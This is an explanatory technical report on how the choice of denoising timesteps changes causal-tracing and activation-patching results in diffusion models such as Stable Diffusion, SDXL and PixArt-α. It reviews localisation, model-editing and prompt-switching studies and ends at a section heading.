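# How the denoising timestep changes causal-tracing results in diffusion models

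## What is causal tracing in a diffusion model, and where does the timestep come in?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given output. The experimenter damages the input so that the output goes wrong, restores one internal state from an undamaged run, and checks whether the output recovers. Researchers developed the method on language models, which predict the next word in a single pass through the network. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates an image by running the same network dozens or hundreds of times, each time on a slightly less noisy version of the image. Each layer therefore has a separate internal state for each pass, or timestep, and the experimenter must choose the timesteps at which to restore the clean state.

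### From noise to image

The first half of a diffusion model involves no learning. It takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, that is, with an independent random value for every pixel. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, write the mixture as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t indexes the noise level. The number ᾱ_t lies between 0 and 1 and falls as t rises. It is the product of the factors 1 − β_s for all timesteps s up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise added at timestep s. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" uses 1,000 timesteps, with β increasing linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the image's weight, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.95 at t = 100, 0.28 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1,000, so most of the signal is gone by the halfway point.

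The learned half runs in the other direction. Training gives a network, ε_θ, noisy images together with their timesteps and fits it to predict the noise in them. To make a new image, the sampler draws pure noise x_T and then repeats one update from t = T down to t = 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t · z

Here α_t is 1 − β_t, z is fresh noise (zero at the last step) and σ_t sets its size. Each step predicts the noise, subtracts a portion of it, rescales the result, adds a little new noise and passes the image to the next step. Ho and colleagues use one network with the same parameters at every timestep, and feed t in as a vector of sines and cosines. A given layer has the same weights at t = 900 and at t = 100, but it receives a different image and a different t, so its activations differ.

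A sampler doesn't have to visit every timestep. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) used 1,000 timesteps but generated their images in 250 sampling steps, where a sampling step is one pass through the loop. The timestep counts down while the sampling step counts up, and readers often confuse the two because some papers report one and some the other. Under either numbering, the early steps are the noisy ones, with high t, and the late steps are the nearly clean ones.

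### How the prompt gets in

Stable Diffusion runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. To do this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that reconstructs it. With the autoencoder that Peebles and Xie took from Stable Diffusion, a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers each. The formulas above still apply, with z_t in place of x_t, and the decoder runs only once, after the loop ends, to turn the last latent into pixels.

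A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each word. The image network reads them through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the image features, and the keys K and values V come from the text; d is the length of a query. Each position in the image compares its query with every word's key, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the words' values. The text encoder doesn't receive the timestep t. It runs once per prompt, and every sampling step uses the same text vectors, so restoring a clean state inside the encoder affects every step unless the experimenter supplies different vectors to different steps. But the queries come from the current latent, so what a position draws from the text can change from step to step.

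Most tracing papers study one of two designs for the image network. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid of features in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this U-Net as having attention at three resolutions, with cross-attention to the text at each, and says the timestep enters through normalisation layers that rescale the features. The other design is the diffusion transformer. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into small patches (256 for a 32 × 32 latent and patches two positions wide) and pass them through a stack of identical blocks at a single resolution. The timestep t again enters through normalisation. A small network computes a scale and a shift from t and the class label, and these are the same for every patch.

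Peebles and Xie used class labels rather than text. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via $\mu$P* (2025) lists text-driven successors to their model, including PixArt-α, which adds cross-attention layers, and MMDiT, which keeps separate parameters for image and text and lets both attend to each other in a joint attention layer. Models like MMDiT have no separate cross-attention layer to restore.

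One more component acts at every step. Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely, and most generators strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict the noise both with the condition c and without it, by replacing c with a null token in a random share of the training examples. During sampling they compute both predictions at each step and combine them:

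ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, c) − w · ε_θ(z_t)

At guidance strength w = 0, only the conditional prediction is used, and a larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose restoring a layer shifts the conditional prediction by δ. The combined prediction then shifts by (1 + w)δ if the experimenter leaves the unconditional pass alone, but only by δ if the restoration shifts both passes by δ. The same layer at the same step can therefore look several times more or less influential, depending on the guidance strength and on which pass received the clean state.

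### Three runs

Causal tracing applies an idea from statistics called causal mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defined the part of an effect that travels through a chosen set of paths, in a way that also holds for nonlinear systems. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with a drug that gives patients headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In the paper's experiments, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head of a language model. Experimenters can run the same case through a network under both treatments, which they can't do with a patient.

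Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the three-run procedure in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first gave GPT-2 XL prompts to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded every internal state. They then ran each prompt again with noise added to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one state, at one layer and one token, to its recorded value. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

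Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, as follows.

1. In the clean run, the experimenter fixes the starting noise, generates an image from the intact prompt ("a house in the style of Van Gogh", say) and stores the output of the chosen layer at every sampling step.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter starts from the same noise but damages the prompt, for instance by adding random numbers to the vector for "Van Gogh". The house may survive; the style should not.
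3. In the restored run, the prompt stays damaged and the starting noise stays the same, but at certain sampling steps the experimenter overwrites the layer's output with the one stored from the clean run at the same step. All other computation proceeds as usual.

The starting noise has to match across runs because different noise would give a different picture even with the same prompt. If the sampler adds fresh noise during denoising, that noise has to match too.

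At the first sampling step, the clean and corrupted runs have the same latent, so the layer's states differ only because the prompts do. From the second step on, the latents differ too. A clean state from late in the process reflects both the intact prompt and the image generated so far, and restoring it copies both into the corrupted run. A large effect from restoring a late state is therefore weak evidence that the layer was using the prompt at that step.

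Copying states between runs is generally called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the clean states they replace are necessary to maintain it. They call the first direction "denoising", which is unrelated to the denoising that a diffusion model performs.

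### The effect of a set of steps

For Meng and colleagues a location was a cell in a grid of layers and words. The model ran once, each cell held one clean state, and the output was a probability for the next token. (A language model that writes a whole paragraph does run in a loop, but their measurement ended with the first prediction.) In a diffusion model each layer has as many clean states as there are sampling steps. A location is incomplete until the experimenter has also named the set of steps, S, at which the copying takes place. The indirect effect then reads

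E(layer, S) = score(restored at steps S) − score(corrupted)

where the score is some number for how well the finished image fits the intact prompt; CLIPScore, the similarity between an image and a caption as the model CLIP computes it, is a common choice. Dividing by the damage gives a normalised effect:

E_norm(layer, S) = [score(restored at steps S) − score(corrupted)] / [score(clean) − score(corrupted)]

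Zero means no recovery and one means full recovery, though values can fall outside that range. When the damage is slight, dividing by it can make small, incidental variations in the image look like large effects.

The set S can contain every step, a single step, a range of consecutive steps, or all steps from a chosen point onwards. Testing each step separately for every layer gives a layer-step map, but this takes a lot of computation. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the U-Net, so with 50 sampling steps the map requires 3,500 restored images for one prompt and one draw of noise.

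Why should the choice of S change the answer? Write G_t for everything that happens in one sampling step, and c′ for the damaged prompt. The corrupted run is then a chain of functions, each inside the next:

z_0 = G_1( G_2( … G_T(z_T, c′) … , c′), c′)

Restoring a layer at step t directly changes only G_t. But the output of G_t is the input of G_{t−1}, so every later step receives a different latent than in the corrupted run, and every layer in those steps computes something different, including layers that were not restored. The effect of an early restoration has many steps in which to spread, but it can also fade over those steps because each is still conditioned on the corrupted prompt. A late restoration avoids this fading, but it acts on a latent that the corrupted prompt has already shaped.

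In an invented example, the clean image scores 0.30 and the corrupted one 0.20, so the damage is 0.10. Restoring a layer raises the score to 0.28 when done in the early half of the steps, 0.21 in the late half, and 0.29 at all steps. The normalised effects are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. An experimenter who restored the layer at every step would report an effect of 0.9 and could not tell that nearly all of it came from the early half.

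In this example the two halves add up to the whole, but they do not have to. The table compares it with two other invented examples that have the same clean and corrupted scores. Normalised effects are in parentheses.

| Invented case | Early half only | Late half only | All steps | Sum of the two halves' effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early half does most of the work | 0.28 (0.8) | 0.21 (0.1) | 0.29 (0.9) | 0.9 |
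| Either half suffices | 0.29 (0.9) | 0.29 (0.9) | 0.29 (0.9) | 1.8 |
| Only both halves together suffice | 0.20 (0.0) | 0.20 (0.0) | 0.29 (0.9) | 0.0 |

If restoring the layer during either half of the denoising steps is enough to recover the full effect, the two halves' effects add up to twice the all-step effect. This can happen because each step builds on the last. Once an early restoration puts the image back on course, the layer's later states already resemble the clean ones, so overwriting them changes very little. In the same case, leaving either half out of an all-step restoration would not reduce the effect, and both halves would look dispensable. If both halves are needed, testing each half alone finds no effect, and testing single steps can miss the effect in the same way. These two cases are Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate and AND gate, with steps in place of components.

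How often real networks behave in these ways is an empirical question. Vig and colleagues changed all of a language model's attention heads at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of changing each head alone. The two differed by at most 11.3 per cent, which is close to additive, though the result concerns heads within one pass, not successive passes. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point to backup heads in language models, which take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a task. In one study, backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

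## What did the first tracing studies measure, and what does restoring at every step hide?

In a study of Stable Diffusion v1.4 (preprint 2023; ICLR 2024), Basu and colleagues made the simplest choice of S, restoring a layer's clean states at every sampling step. They tested whether each layer's clean states alone could bring back the image content lost when a word was damaged.

### The experiment

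The U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 70 layers by the paper's count: 26 in the half that shrinks the grid, 5 in the middle and 39 in the half that enlarges it. Going by the layers' names, 16 are cross-attention layers and 16 are self-attention layers, which pass information between positions in the image. There are also 16 feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and 22 residual blocks made of convolutions.

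Basu and colleagues built the captions from templates. For objects, they combined 24 things with 7 places to get 168 captions (the printed list has "tv" twice, so a few may be duplicates). For style they combined 80 objects with 7 artists or styles, and for colour the same 80 objects with 7 colours, which gives 560 captions each. For action they paired 14 animals with eating, running, sitting and sprinting, which gives 56. They also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about number, but left these out of the main analysis because the undamaged model often got them wrong, and restoration can't recover what the clean run didn't show.

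For each caption, they did the three runs with DDIM, a sampler that in its usual form adds no fresh noise during sampling. They computed each restored image's CLIPScore with the original caption and called a layer causal if the score passed a threshold, which they set using a few human ratings.

Their formula for the restored run uses the restored network in both the conditional and unconditional terms of classifier-free guidance, but the paper doesn't specify which clean pass supplied the states for the unconditional term. Whether guidance amplified a restoration depends on that choice, so the absolute size of the effects is hard to compare with other studies, though the ranking of layers may not be affected.

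### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

Causal layers were spread across the U-Net, and the set of causal layers differed by attribute. For each attribute, the table lists one causal and one non-causal layer from the paper's examples.

| Attribute | Example caption | Restoring this layer brought the attribute back | Restoring this layer did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "photo of a vase in a room" | A residual block in the second stage of the shrinking half | The first cross-attention layer |
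| Style | "airplane in the style of van gogh" | The first self-attention layer | The last cross-attention layer of the shrinking half |
| Colour | "a blue car" | A feed-forward layer in the second stage of the shrinking half | The feed-forward layer in the middle |
| Action | "A giraffe eating" | The cross-attention layer in the middle | The last cross-attention layer of the shrinking half |

Of the four attributes, the first self-attention layer was causal only for style, and the middle cross-attention layer was causal only for action. Basu and colleagues write in their introduction that cross-attention layers are not causally important, which is too strong given their result for action. They also report a higher density of causal layers in the enlarging half of the U-Net, but don't make clear whether they mean the number of causal layers or their share of the layers in that half. A higher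 number would be unsurprising, because that half holds 39 of the 70 layers.

The result for the text encoder was much simpler. The encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and Basu and colleagues restored these 24 layers one at a time at individual words. Only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject brought the attribute back. This was true for objects, style, colour and action, and they found the same result in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger encoder. In GPT-style language models, by contrast, Meng and colleagues had found the decisive states in feed-forward layers around the middle of the network.

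Basu and colleagues then used the encoder result to edit the model. They recomputed one weight matrix in that first self-attention layer so that "Van Gogh", for example, would produce the same state as "painting". After an edit meant to update the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, then in office, the images' CLIPScore fell from 0.28 to 0.23 with the old answer and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 with the new one. The same kind of edit in the encoder's later self-attention layers had no useful effect. These results are good evidence for the location because they come from a different intervention, but they are not evidence about timing, because every sampling step uses the altered text vectors.

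### What the sum over steps conceals

The paper reports no results for a single step or a range of steps in the main text of either version or in the preprint's appendices. Each layer gets one score per image, which combines the layer's effects across all denoising steps.

The style layer and the action layer are both causal, but the style layer might affect the image in the last third of the steps and the action layer in the first few, or both might affect it throughout. Restoring at every step would produce the same two entries in the paper's chart in either case. So when Basu and colleagues conclude that different attributes depend on different layers, part of that difference could be in when the layers act. This matters for understanding how the model builds an image, but not for editing the model permanently.

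The word "distributed" has the same weakness. Suppose that only two or three layers matter for an object at any given step, but that these layers change during denoising, so that a dozen have mattered by the end. If restoring a layer at the steps where it matters is enough to recover the object, restoring at every step would mark all twelve as causal. Knowledge would then look spread across the network even though it was concentrated at each step. All-step scores cannot distinguish this network from one in which the same twelve layers are interchangeable at every step.

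The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so in any pass through the network it runs before that pass has added any prompt information to the image features. At the first sampling step, the clean and corrupted runs still share a latent, so this layer's states are identical in both runs and restoring them changes nothing. From the second step on, the states differ only because the latents do.

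Any Van Gogh style that this layer helps restore must therefore have reached it through the clean run's partly finished picture. The paper describes the layer as storing knowledge about style. A more cautious reading is that the layer passes on style already present in the latent, and that copying its clean states feeds the clean picture's style into the corrupted run at every step. The residual block that restored objects comes after three cross-attention layers, so its clean states can carry information from the prompt at the first step. Although the two layers have the same label, they differ at least in when they can begin to influence the picture.

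Copying at every step also makes recovery easier than one might think. Consider the extreme case, where the experimenter copies the clean run's final noise prediction into the corrupted run instead of the output of some layer inside the network. Both runs start from z_T. With the clean prediction in place, the first update produces the clean run's next latent exactly:

z_{T−1}(restored) = z_{T−1}(clean)

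The second update does the same for z_{T−2}, and so on down to z_0. The restored image matches the clean one pixel for pixel, whatever the caption, attribute or damage. This match doesn't help locate the attribute in the model, because the experimenter has just replayed the clean run.

None of the 70 layers is a complete bottleneck, because shortcuts and residual connections carry other features around each one. But a layer near the output has fewer corrupted computations after it than a layer near the input, so it comes closer to being one. This may partly explain why causal layers were denser in the enlarging half. It also fits another test in the paper, where certain layers restored the object even after noise had replaced the whole caption in the later cross-attention layers. If the copying stopped after one step, the replay would end, because the network would use the damaged prompt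 again for its next prediction. A layer's measured effect would then include only what its one clean state had put into the latent.

The all-step design is more informative about layers that failed the test, because a layer that can't rescue the attribute with clean states at all 50 steps will rarely do so with clean states at five. An exception could arise if restoring a layer helps early but does harm late. Late clean states carry the layout of the clean picture, and the corrupted run may have a different layout by then. Copying features for a vase on the left into an image with a table on the left could spoil what an early restoration had repaired. The early benefit and late harm would then cancel, and the layer would count as non-causal. The all-step scores don't show how often this happens.

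The encoder finding is an all-step result too. The experimenters restored the state only once, but that repaired the prompt for the whole process. The tidy answer of a single causal state therefore leaves open whether the repaired prompt was needed for three steps or for all of them. Testing this would be simple. Write c_cor for the text vectors from the damaged encoder run and c_res for those from the run with one state restored. The experimenter then gives the U-Net

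c_t = c_res if t is in S, and c_cor otherwise

and varies S. This needs no access to the U-Net's internal states, and since both sets of vectors can be computed in advance, each new choice of S costs one more image. The clean state in the encoder also contains nothing but text. A late restoration of this kind would be free of the problem that affects late states in the U-Net, which bring part of the clean picture with them.

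### The cost of a full map

The all-step design needs 70 restored images per caption and seed, while a full layer-step map needs 3,500 at 50 sampling steps, a common setting (the paper doesn't state its own). For the 1,344 captions covering the four main attributes, with one seed each, the all-step design needs 94,080 images and the full map 4,704,000. At an assumed two seconds per image on one processor, the all-step design takes a little over two days and the full map about 109.

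An experimenter can nearly halve the computation for the single-step map by saving the corrupted run's latent at every step. The restored run is identical to the corrupted run until the step at which the restoration happens, so it can start from the latent saved there. A restoration at step 1 then requires computing 50 steps, a restoration at step 50 requires one, and the average is 25.5. The map still takes about 25 times as much computation as the all-step version.

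| Design, for one caption and one seed | Restored images | Sampling steps to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer at all 50 steps | 70 | 3,500 |
| Each layer in five bands of ten steps, with saved latents | 350 | 10,500 |
| Each layer at each single step, with saved latents | 3,500 | 89,250 |
| Each layer at each single step, every image from the start | 3,500 | 175,000 |

Restoring in bands of ten steps looks like the best tradeoff between detail and compute here, though it takes three times the compute of the all-step design. It would miss changes inside a band, but it would separate a layer that works early from one that works late. Its effects should also be easier to detect than those of restoring a single step. One clean state out of 50 may shift the final image so little that hardly any cell of a single-step map rises above the random variation between images. The experimenter would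 then need more seeds per cell, which would further increase the compute.

The compute required doesn't fully explain why the single-step map is missing. A full map for 20 captions, five per attribute, needs 70,000 images, fewer than an all-step trace of the whole caption set. Basu and colleagues wanted to find a place to edit the model, and for that purpose tracing many captions with restoration at every step was a reasonable use of the same compute.

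### SDXL, DeepFloyd and a different prompt for a few layers

Follow-up work found that tracing worked less well on some other models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) extends the all-step procedure to SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion with two text encoders, and to DeepFloyd, which denoises pixels directly and encodes its prompt with the language model T5. Causal layers were sparse in SDXL's U-Net, and no layer stood out in DeepFloyd. Neither model had the single decisive encoder state that made Stable Diffusion v1.4 easy to edit, so that result now looks specific to certain models and their encoders.

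The negative result in DeepFloyd is more informative than a positive one would have been, because the experiment restored each layer at every step. No single layer was sufficient at any set of steps, unless restoring it helped at early steps and did harm at later ones. The layers may still matter in combination, which restoring them one at a time would miss, just as single-step tests miss steps that matter only together.

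The paper's answer was a second method, LocoGen, which changes what some layers read and leaves their outputs alone. It works as follows.

1. The experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one attribute, for instance "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house".
2. The first prompt goes to most of the cross-attention layers. A small group of adjacent ones, W, receives the second.
3. The model generates an image with this split prompt, and the experimenter measures how much of the attribute is left.
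4. The experimenter moves the group along the network and repeats the generation. The position at which the attribute fades most marks the layers that control it.

In the second step, the text that cross-attention layer l reads is

c_l = c_2 if l is in W, and c_1 otherwise

where c_1 and c_2 are the text vectors of the two prompts. In several Stable Diffusion models and in SDXL, a small group of cross-attention layers turned out to control style, objects or facts, and the researchers could then edit those layers directly.

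This result can be consistent with the earlier study, which attributed most of the effect to self-attention layers and residual blocks, because the two methods measure different things. Tracing tests whether one layer's clean states are sufficient to recover an attribute while the other layers still receive a damaged prompt. A single cross-attention layer is unlikely to be sufficient, since Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 15 others. LocoGen starts from an intact prompt and tests whether the attribute survives when a few layers stop receiving information about it, which is closer to a test of necessity. A group of layers can easily be necessary even if no single layer in it is sufficient.

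LocoGen has a further advantage for questions about timing. It changes only the keys and values of the chosen layers, which the layers compute from text alone, so no part of another image enters the run. If switching the prompt in layers W at a late step removed the Van Gogh style, one could conclude that those layers were still using the prompt at that step. A late restoration in tracing doesn't support that conclusion, because the copied state contains features of the clean picture.

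*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies the second prompt, c_2, to the chosen layers, W, at every step t from T down to 1, and reports no results for particular steps. To test a set of steps S, the layers in W would only need to receive c_2 when t is in S and c_1 at all other steps. With 16 cross-attention layers and groups of two, there are 15 positions to test, so a complete map over 50 single steps would take 750 images per pair of prompts, about a fifth of the number needed to trace all 70 layers.

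## At which steps does the prompt itself decide the image?

An experimenter can learn a good deal about timing without copying or editing any internal state. The simplest method is to give the network one text at some sampling steps and another text, or none, at the rest.

Switching between a damaged prompt and the intact one in this way amounts to restoring the text in every cross-attention layer at once, which limits what tracing can find in those layers. Suppose a lost vase doesn't return when all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 receive the intact text during the last ten steps. Supplying the text to only one of those layers during the same steps is then unlikely to bring the vase back, unless the other layers counteract its effect. This limit doesn't apply to copying a layer's whole clean output, because that output also carries features of the clean picture. The text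 experiment is still a useful control in that case. If copying the output late in denoising brings back the vase and supplying the intact text at the same steps doesn't, the vase came from the picture features in the copied output.

### Taking the text away

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the text at a chosen step partway through generation for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. After that step, the sampler used only the unconditional prediction from classifier-free guidance. They number their 50 sampling steps backwards, from t = 50 (pure noise) to t = 1.

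Images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 had a CLIPScore of 31.0 out of 100 when the text was present for all 50 steps, 30.5 when it was present for only about the first 20, and 16.7 when there was practically no text. The table converts such scores to the normalised scale used for tracing, where 0 is the score with practically no text and 1 is the score with text throughout.

| Model and sampler | Text in first 20% of steps | First 40% | First 60% | First 80% |
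|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, DDIM, 50 steps | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1, DDIM, 50 steps | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixArt-α, DDIM, 50 steps | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| PixArt-α, DPM-Solver, 25 steps | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In both versions of Stable Diffusion, nearly all of the prompt's effect that CLIPScore can detect occurs in the first two-fifths of the steps. Yi and colleagues recommend dropping the text after that to save computation. (Their prose reports a 27 per cent saving for removal at t = 20, but their table lists that saving at t = 30.) PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, needs the text for longer, and how much longer depends on the sampler. DDIM may suit this model badly, since even with the text kept for every step its images scored 28.2, against 30.7 with DPM-Solver.

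Comparing pixels gives a slightly different result from CLIPScore. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, Yi and colleagues measured the average pixel distance between each image and the one generated with text at every step. The distance was 0.195 with practically no text and 0.043, or 22 per cent as much, with text in only the first 40 per cent of steps. Text in the later steps therefore still changes the image, but we can't tell from the distance whether it changes the texture of a coat or moves the whole coat by a few pixels.

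Removing the text in this way also removes guidance, which amplifies the text's effect. This strengthens the result for late steps, because the images hardly get worse even when both are lost. For early steps, it is unclear whether the damage comes from losing the text or losing the amplification. Image editing has a similar problem, because switching a model from editing to plain generation changes both the source image and the text. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) therefore includes runs that change only one of the two.

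Yi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, leaving out the prompt at the start and adding it later. The images quickly became less similar to the normal one as the researchers extended the start without a prompt to about 20 steps. But they compared the images with each other, not with the prompt, so a prompt added at step 20 might still produce a different picture that fits it well.

An experiment in *Diffusion in Diffusion* (2023), which *SOWing Information* (2024) presents again, avoids this problem by comparing the image with the text. The researchers generated each image in 1,000 steps and gave the network a prompt during only one 100-step window. An early window pulled the image towards the text, and a late window had almost no effect. This is the text version of restoring a band of steps. As with any short band, 100 late steps may be too few to show an effect that 500 would produce.

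### What Yi and colleagues mean by the first stage

Yi and colleagues conclude from these tests that the prompt acts mainly in the first stage of denoising. They define that stage by what happens in the picture and don't say at which step it ends. For each word, they compared the outlines in its cross-attention map, which shows how strongly each image position attends to that word, with the outlines in the finished image. The two matched quickly, and in one example the object's shape was already visible at t = 40, after about ten steps.

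The conclusion therefore means that the prompt has most of its influence while the overall shape is forming. These two gradual changes overlap in time, but that doesn't establish that the prompt stops mattering because the shape is complete. PixArt-α would be a good test because it needs the text for longer under DDIM. If its shapes also formed later, there would be much stronger evidence for the link, but the outlines were measured in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

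### Switching to another prompt

Replacing the prompt with a second one is a stricter test than removing the text for whether the first prompt has already determined the image. Removal only ends the first prompt's influence, while a second prompt also steers the image toward something else.

Yi and colleagues switched only the end-of-text token. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the vector for this last token can contain information from the whole prompt, and Stable Diffusion fills the unused places in its input with more copies of the token. For 3,000 pairs of prompts, they combined the words of prompt A with the end tokens of prompt B. The resulting images matched B better than A, scoring 0.44 for B and 0.33 for A on BLIP-VQA, which uses a question-answering model to check an image for the things a prompt mentions.

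Yi and colleagues then used B's end tokens only from t = 50 down to a chosen start step, and A's end tokens after that. As they raised the start step, the fit with B fell only slightly until the step came close to 50. So a few noisy steps with B's end tokens were enough to establish most of their influence, even though A's words were present throughout. The scores are plotted on a relative scale from worst to best, so the curves show the timing of the effect better than its size.

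He, Wang and colleagues (2024) switched the entire prompt in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion* (known as AID). They prompted the model for a photo of a dog in the first 5 of 25 steps and a photo of a car in the remaining 20, and it produced a dog. They show one series of images and report no score for it.

An older example points the other way. Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022), in *eDiff-I*, switched from a prompt about a lemur with cards to one about a lion with honey. When the second prompt governed the last 60 per cent of the steps, it completely overrode the first. (The caption describes the percentages as time spent on the first prompt, but its account of the images only makes sense if they give the second prompt's share.)

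| Experiment | First prompt's share of the steps | Resulting image |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 20% | Shows the first prompt's object |
| Balaji and colleagues | 40% | Follows the second prompt |
| Balaji and colleagues | 70% | Mixes the two, with the second prompt's lion and honey |
| Balaji and colleagues | 93% | Looks the same as with the first prompt throughout |
| *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023) | 60% | Fits the first prompt |
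| Kim (2026), in *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* | 50% | About 90% committed to the first prompt |

It is hard to reconcile a dog that can no longer be replaced after 20 per cent of the steps with a lemur that still can be after 70 per cent. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since a lemur's outline suits a lion much better than a dog's outline suits a car. The models and their noise schedules also differ, so the same share of steps may not leave the same amount of noise. Each result is illustrated with only one pair of prompts, so chance could also account for much of the difference.

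Newer models have replaced the ones used in the experiments of 2022 to 2024. Kim's experiment is the most direct repetition on recent models. He switched prompts during generation in SDXL and in FLUX, which uses joint attention. Switching stopped having an effect after the first few steps in FLUX and near the middle of the run in SDXL. This supports the general finding of 2022 that the prompt has little effect in late steps, but it gives no reason to expect the same boundary in every model.

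Kim also strengthened the prompt's influence inside the attention layers. Doing this only in the early part of the run gave nearly the whole gain on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right number and arrangement, while doing it only in the later part gave none. But Kim's early part ends when half of the total attention to the prompt has accumulated. In SDXL that attention is almost constant across steps, so the cut-off falls near the midpoint, at step 26 of 50, and doesn't measure when the prompt loses its influence.

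Some researchers compare the model's predictions at individual steps instead of finished images. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, the predictions for a rare prompt and for a more common substitute grow more alike as denoising proceeds, though the point at which they are close enough to swap varies with the random seed. In Self Forcing, a video model that needs only a few steps, the predictions also respond to the prompt mostly at the start. *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026) reports that switching the prompt changed the predicted clean frames by a relative 0.62 at step 1, 0.19 at step 2 and 0.03 at step 4.

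### Object, layout, colour, style and texture

These experiments mostly concern the object in the picture. There is good evidence that the object is settled early, from several models and from measured scores as well as examples. The lemur is the exception.

Layout also settles early, though the best-known evidence is indirect. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) edited images with Google's Imagen. They used the new prompt at every step rather than switching partway, but for a chosen share of the steps, beginning with the noisiest, they reused the original image's cross-attention maps, which control where things are drawn. Without the reused maps, the composition could change entirely. When the maps were reused at every step, a prompt for a car produced a bicycle because the original image contained one. Hertz and colleagues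 infer from example images that the early steps determine the composition. The outline measurements of Yi and colleagues are consistent with this.

It is less clear when the prompt decides colour. The prompts that Yi and colleagues wrote themselves include 33 colours and 23 textures, but their timing curves don't separate colour prompts from the others. When they swapped the end tokens at all steps, the object usually came from B's end token, while a colour named in A's words sometimes survived. An image can therefore take its object and its colour from different text vectors. Their timing could also differ, but this result doesn't show that it does. Kim's early strengthening improved the matching of attributes to objects, so early steps can affect such matches, and none of these experiments shows that colour settles late.

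Hertz and colleagues turned a castle into a child's drawing of a castle while keeping its composition. This shows that style can be separated from layout, but it doesn't show when the model fixes style. This report therefore also has to assume that style is fixed late.

Late settling has been easier to measure for texture and other fine detail, at least in the picture. Yi and colleagues found that the fine-grained part of the latent approaches its final form later than the coarse part. But the words describing texture could still act early. The network could use "woollen" at step 5 to form a rough patch that only wool would fit, then draw the fibres at step 45 without using the word again. Yi and colleagues saw something like this with reference photographs, which some generators accept alongside text to reproduce a particular face or object. After they removed both the photograph and the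 text for the last 20 of 50 steps, the example images still showed the specific details of the reference.

The prompt may still be useful at late steps. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a program to choose the prompt separately for different steps of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the program learned to use longer prompts at later steps. When it controlled only the prompt, Gemini, acting as judge, preferred its images to the default ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons. The longer late prompts may have added detail. But Gemini's preferences had also served as the training reward. The program changed the early prompts too, so the improvement could have come from those.

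### Why the layers still matter

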